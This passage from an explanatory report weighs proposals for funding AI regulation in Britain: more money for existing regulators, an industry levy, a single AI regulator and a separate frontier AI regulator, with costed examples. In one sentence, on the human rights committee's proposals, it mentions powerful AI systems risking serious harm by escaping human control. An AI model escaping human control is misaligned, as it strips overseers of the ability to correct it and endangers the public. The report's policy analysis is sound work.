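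Uuk also summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement. The reporters identified a legal obstacle too, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A bigger safety unit might have understood the Hugging Face incident sooner, but it would still have had to establish whether the Act covered what OpenAI did.

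## What has been proposed to pay for regulating AI in Britain?

Parliamentary committees and the chair of the EHRC have made four main proposals since 2024. Only one of them, an industry levy, would raise money. Ministers could pay for the other three, which are spending proposals, from taxes, a levy or both.

| Proposal | Who made it | Who would probably pay | What it would fund | Main objection |
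|---|---|---|---|---|
| More money for existing regulators | Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the EHRC, February 2026 | Taxpayers, and companies that already pay regulators' fees | AI casework and joint projects | Leaves gaps in regulators' powers |
| Industry levy | Commons science committee, May 2024 | AI companies, and through them their customers | Regulators' AI work | Hard to decide which companies and sales to charge |
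| Single AI regulator | Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Taxpayers at first, perhaps companies later | Approving, monitoring and withdrawing AI systems | Overlaps with regulators that know their own fields |
| Frontier AI regulator | Commons business committee, November 2026 | Taxpayers or the few companies it regulates | Enforcing rules on developers of the most capable models | Needs the same specialists as the institute |

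### Paying existing regulators to work together

At the February hearing of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether AI needed its own regulator, as medicines have. Stephenson replied that the government should first fund existing regulators properly, including for working together. She accepted that there might be gaps and said areas such as social security might need extra regulation.

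A small regulator can save money by working with other regulators. Stephenson said healthcare was well regulated, so the EHRC could work with the regulators there to make sure they considered equality when dealing with AI. Those regulators already know how hospitals and medical devices work, so the EHRC would only have to supply its knowledge of discrimination law. In social security, it would have to do much more of the work itself.

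Cooperation between regulators is currently uneven. Ofcom and the ICO share an office and both belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The EHRC is not a member, so it had no direct share of the £800,000 the government gave the forum in 2025. Ofcom's Andrew Breeze described the EHRC's work with the forum on AI fairness as a one-off project.

This proposal could be fairly cheap. Restoring the EHRC's budget to its 2012 value would cost about £7 million a year. If six regulators each lent two specialists to a joint team, that would add £1.2 million, assuming each specialist costs £100,000.

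But money would not give regulators new powers. None of the three at the hearing could refuse to approve an AI product before it went on sale. William Malcolm of the ICO said organisations had to consult it about higher-risk uses of personal data, but that it had "no veto as such".

### How a levy would work

In its May 2024 report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to agree further funding with regulators. It also asked ministers to consider a "one-off or recurring industry levy" for regulators' AI work, but did not propose a rate or name the companies that should pay.

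The committee compared the £10 million with Microsoft's UK turnover, which its figures imply was about £8.4 billion. A charge of 0.12% on that turnover, or about £1.20 for every £1,000 of sales, would raise £10 million a year. Split equally, that would let each of the 14 regulators employ seven specialists at £100,000 each. A one-off levy would pay them for only a year.

| What the levy would fund | Yearly cost | Charge on £8.4 billion of turnover |
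|---|---|---|
| Restoring the EHRC's budget to its 2012 value | £7 million | 0.08% |
| £10 million for regulators every year | £10 million | 0.12% |
| The AI Security Institute's 2026/27 allocation | £60 million | 0.71% |

A real levy would presumably cover more than one company. If the companies paying it had a combined turnover ten times Microsoft's, the rate needed to raise £10 million would fall to 0.012%.

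Deciding which income to charge would be harder. Much of Microsoft's income comes from products such as Windows and video games, so a levy on its whole turnover would cover much more than AI. If only a tenth of its sales counted as AI, the rate would have to rise from 0.12% to 1.2% to raise the same amount, and the company would have a reason to describe its AI features as ordinary software. A levy on turnover also falls on companies that make no profit. At 0.12%, a loss-making start-up with £5 million of sales would owe £6,000, though ministers could exempt small companies.

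AI companies might pass the cost of a levy on to their customers. After Britain introduced a 2% digital services tax in 2020, Google added a 2% charge for advertisements shown in the country and Amazon raised its sellers' fees by 2%. A 0.12% levy would add less than 3p to a £20 monthly subscription if the company passed on all of it. Taxpayers would also pay a little, because public bodies buy AI products. The United States objected to the 2020 tax and might object to a levy that fell mainly on American companies.

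The MPs suggested that a levy could "supplement or replace" money from the Treasury. Regulators would gain only if ministers left their existing funding alone. If the EHRC received £1 million from a levy and ministers cut its grant by £1 million, it would have no extra money to hire investigators.

### Would a levy make regulators less independent?

A levy could make regulators less dependent on ministers, since they would not have to win the money in each spending review, but this depends on who controls the levy. Ofcom sets its fees according to companies' revenues and how much work it does in each industry, yet the Treasury still caps its total spending.

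A levy might give the companies that pay it influence over regulators. If Microsoft alone provided the £10 million, regulators would have to worry about being unable to pay their specialists should Microsoft reduce its British business. Spreading the levy across many companies would reduce that risk. Setting the rate in law would also help, because a company under investigation could not retaliate by withholding payment.

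Fees for approving individual products carry a different risk, because a regulator that earns money from each application may start to treat applicants as customers and rush its decisions. Many medicines regulators charge such fees, and the MPs noted that the European Medicines Agency combines them with public money. A general levy avoids this risk because a company pays the same whether or not the regulator approves its product.

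### A single AI regulator

In a September 2026 report, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators dealt with some of the harms of AI but that nobody coordinated their work, so some people could not get redress. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

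The regulator would have far more AI duties than any existing body. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes an independent body that could take systems off the market. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before use. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to check high-risk systems for possible harms, and the law would ban some uses, such as inferring people's emotions. The committee also wants to ban very powerful systems that risk causing widespread and serious harm, including by escaping human control, so its proposals cover frontier AI as well as recruitment tools.

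The cost would depend heavily on how many systems counted as high-risk. Suppose companies made 1,000 applications a year and a specialist spent three weeks on each. At 44 working weeks a year, the regulator would need about 68 specialists, costing £6.8 million at £100,000 each. A fee of £6,800 per application would cover their pay. With 10,000 applications, it would need about 680 specialists, costing £68 million, which is more than the institute's allocation. The committee wanted lighter rules for low-risk uses, such as shopping and planning social events, which would keep down the number of applications.

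Taxpayers would probably have to pay for the regulator's first staff, since it could not charge for approvals until it had people to examine the applications. Chakrabarti's comparison with medicines suggests that industry might fund it later, because the medicines regulator gets most of its money that way.

At the hearing, Breeze questioned the comparison by asking whether AI was more like pharmaceuticals, which have a specialist regulator, or a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects Britain mostly leaves to each industry's regulator. A medicine has a defined set of approved uses, but a company can put the same AI model into a game, a recruitment tool or a therapy chatbot. The case for prior approval is therefore strongest for products with a specific, risky use. Breeze said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate the matters Ofcom already understood. A small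 body that only delegated work to existing regulators would cost much less than one with its own inspectors.

Politicians are divided too. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a Lords debate on 4 June in which a member of the previous government opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply common principles and weigh them against their duties on growth and innovation. He also praised the AI Security Institute, so he was defending the arrangement critics had complained about since 2023.

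### A separate regulator for frontier AI

In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a statutory regulator for frontier AI, separate from the institute, which could continue its research while the regulator enforced the law. The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" and wanted the government to protect its access to talent and the voluntary cooperation it gets from companies, but they did not think voluntary cooperation was enough.

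Ritchie and colleagues had already suggested something similar, a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute also called for a regulator that could set conditions for a model's release, intervene when it found harm and compel companies to provide models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

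Some campaigners would give these powers to the AI Security Institute instead. ControlAI, which campaigns for controls on powerful AI, proposed turning it into an independent regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued that the AI Security Institute should be independent of government departments but stay out of regulation. The AI Security Institute seems content with its present role. It wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

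Combining the two roles would let Britain use one team of specialists, but a company might be less willing to show testers an unfinished model, or discuss its weaknesses, if those testers could later fine it. A legal right of access would reduce this problem, but engineers could still comply with the law without volunteering anything useful.

A frontier regulator separate from the AI Security Institute would not have to duplicate all of the institute's spending. Employing 40 specialists, about as many as the EU AI Office has in its safety unit, would cost the regulator £6 million a year in pay at £150,000 each. It could ask the institute to run the tests, so it would not need to duplicate the institute's computing resources, which the institute says include priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. But if all 40 specialists came from the institute, the institute could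 lose up to 40% of its technical staff.

The companies that an AI regulator would oversee are the obvious candidates to pay for it, since there are few of them and they have large revenues. But MPs have pointed out that most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could charge them for selling in Britain, which would work for a paid chatbot but not for an open-weight model that people download free from abroad.

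A frontier regulator would also do little about many present harms. For example, it could not help a job applicant rejected by a simple scoring program, because the program isn't frontier AI. It could still order a developer to fix a model that produces sexual images of real people.

### What ministers have said

In January 2025 ministers responded to the science committee's 2024 report. Whittaker's *Governance of AI* quotes them as saying that existing regulators were usually best placed to deal with the use of AI, and that they were committed to giving regulators "the right expertise and resources". In the financial year that began that April, the EHRC's budget was still about the same in cash terms as in 2012. Wiggin's *Governance of AI* reports that ministers also promised to give the institute a basis in law, to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. This change would not have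 made the institute a regulator.

Whittaker writes that ministers replied to each of the committee's 62 recommendations, but neither he nor Wiggin mentions a reply about the levy.

Ministers had not replied to the human rights committee by 1 December 2026. Nine days after the committee published its report, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, about the government's general approach. He said that ministers were examining how existing institutions and regulation needed to respond, and were keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not rule out a new regulator, but he did not promise one or any money.

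The business committee published its report on 18 November. Governments normally have two months to respond, so a formal reply was not due until January 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated some of his views to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records an exchange in which Burnham set out four principles: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Byrne, whose committee had published the November report, told him that they echoed many of its principles.

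Burnham's principles leave open who should pay for independent verification. He suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how the companies managed risks. The institute could employ those experts, which would raise its costs, or the companies could pay private auditors, which would save taxpayers money but make the auditors dependent on the companies they were checking. Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation before Britain takes over the G20 presidency, so he may not settle these details soon.

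### Which proposals would end the competition for money?

If existing regulators received more tax money, the EHRC and the institute would still compete for Treasury funding, and the Treasury could again favour one over the other. Funding Ofcom or the FCA through extra fees would avoid this, but those regulators need the help less.

A levy has the best chance of closing the funding gap between regulators and the institute, provided that ministers do not cut regulators' grants in return and that the law lets tax-funded bodies such as the EHRC receive the money. Regulators and the institute would still compete for staff. A levy of £10 million a year could pay for about 100 specialists, roughly as many technical experts as the institute employs, and the institute would probably want to hire some of the same people.

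A single AI regulator would compete with the institute for people who can test models, and with the EHRC and the ICO for people who can investigate employers and public bodies. Ministers might also be tempted to fund it with money they now give existing regulators for AI. The EHRC would then have even less for AI cases while still having to enforce equality law.

A frontier regulator would compete mainly with the institute. It might relieve pressure on existing regulators if ministers stopped expecting them to deal with companies that build general-purpose models. But if taxes funded it, the Treasury could count its budget as part of total AI spending and be less willing to give the EHRC more money.

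Ministers could combine these proposals, for example by charging frontier developers £6 million a year for the specialists at their own regulator and raising the EHRC's grant by £7 million from taxes. The EHRC would then compete with the institute for only £7 million of public money, about 12% of the institute's £60 million allocation.
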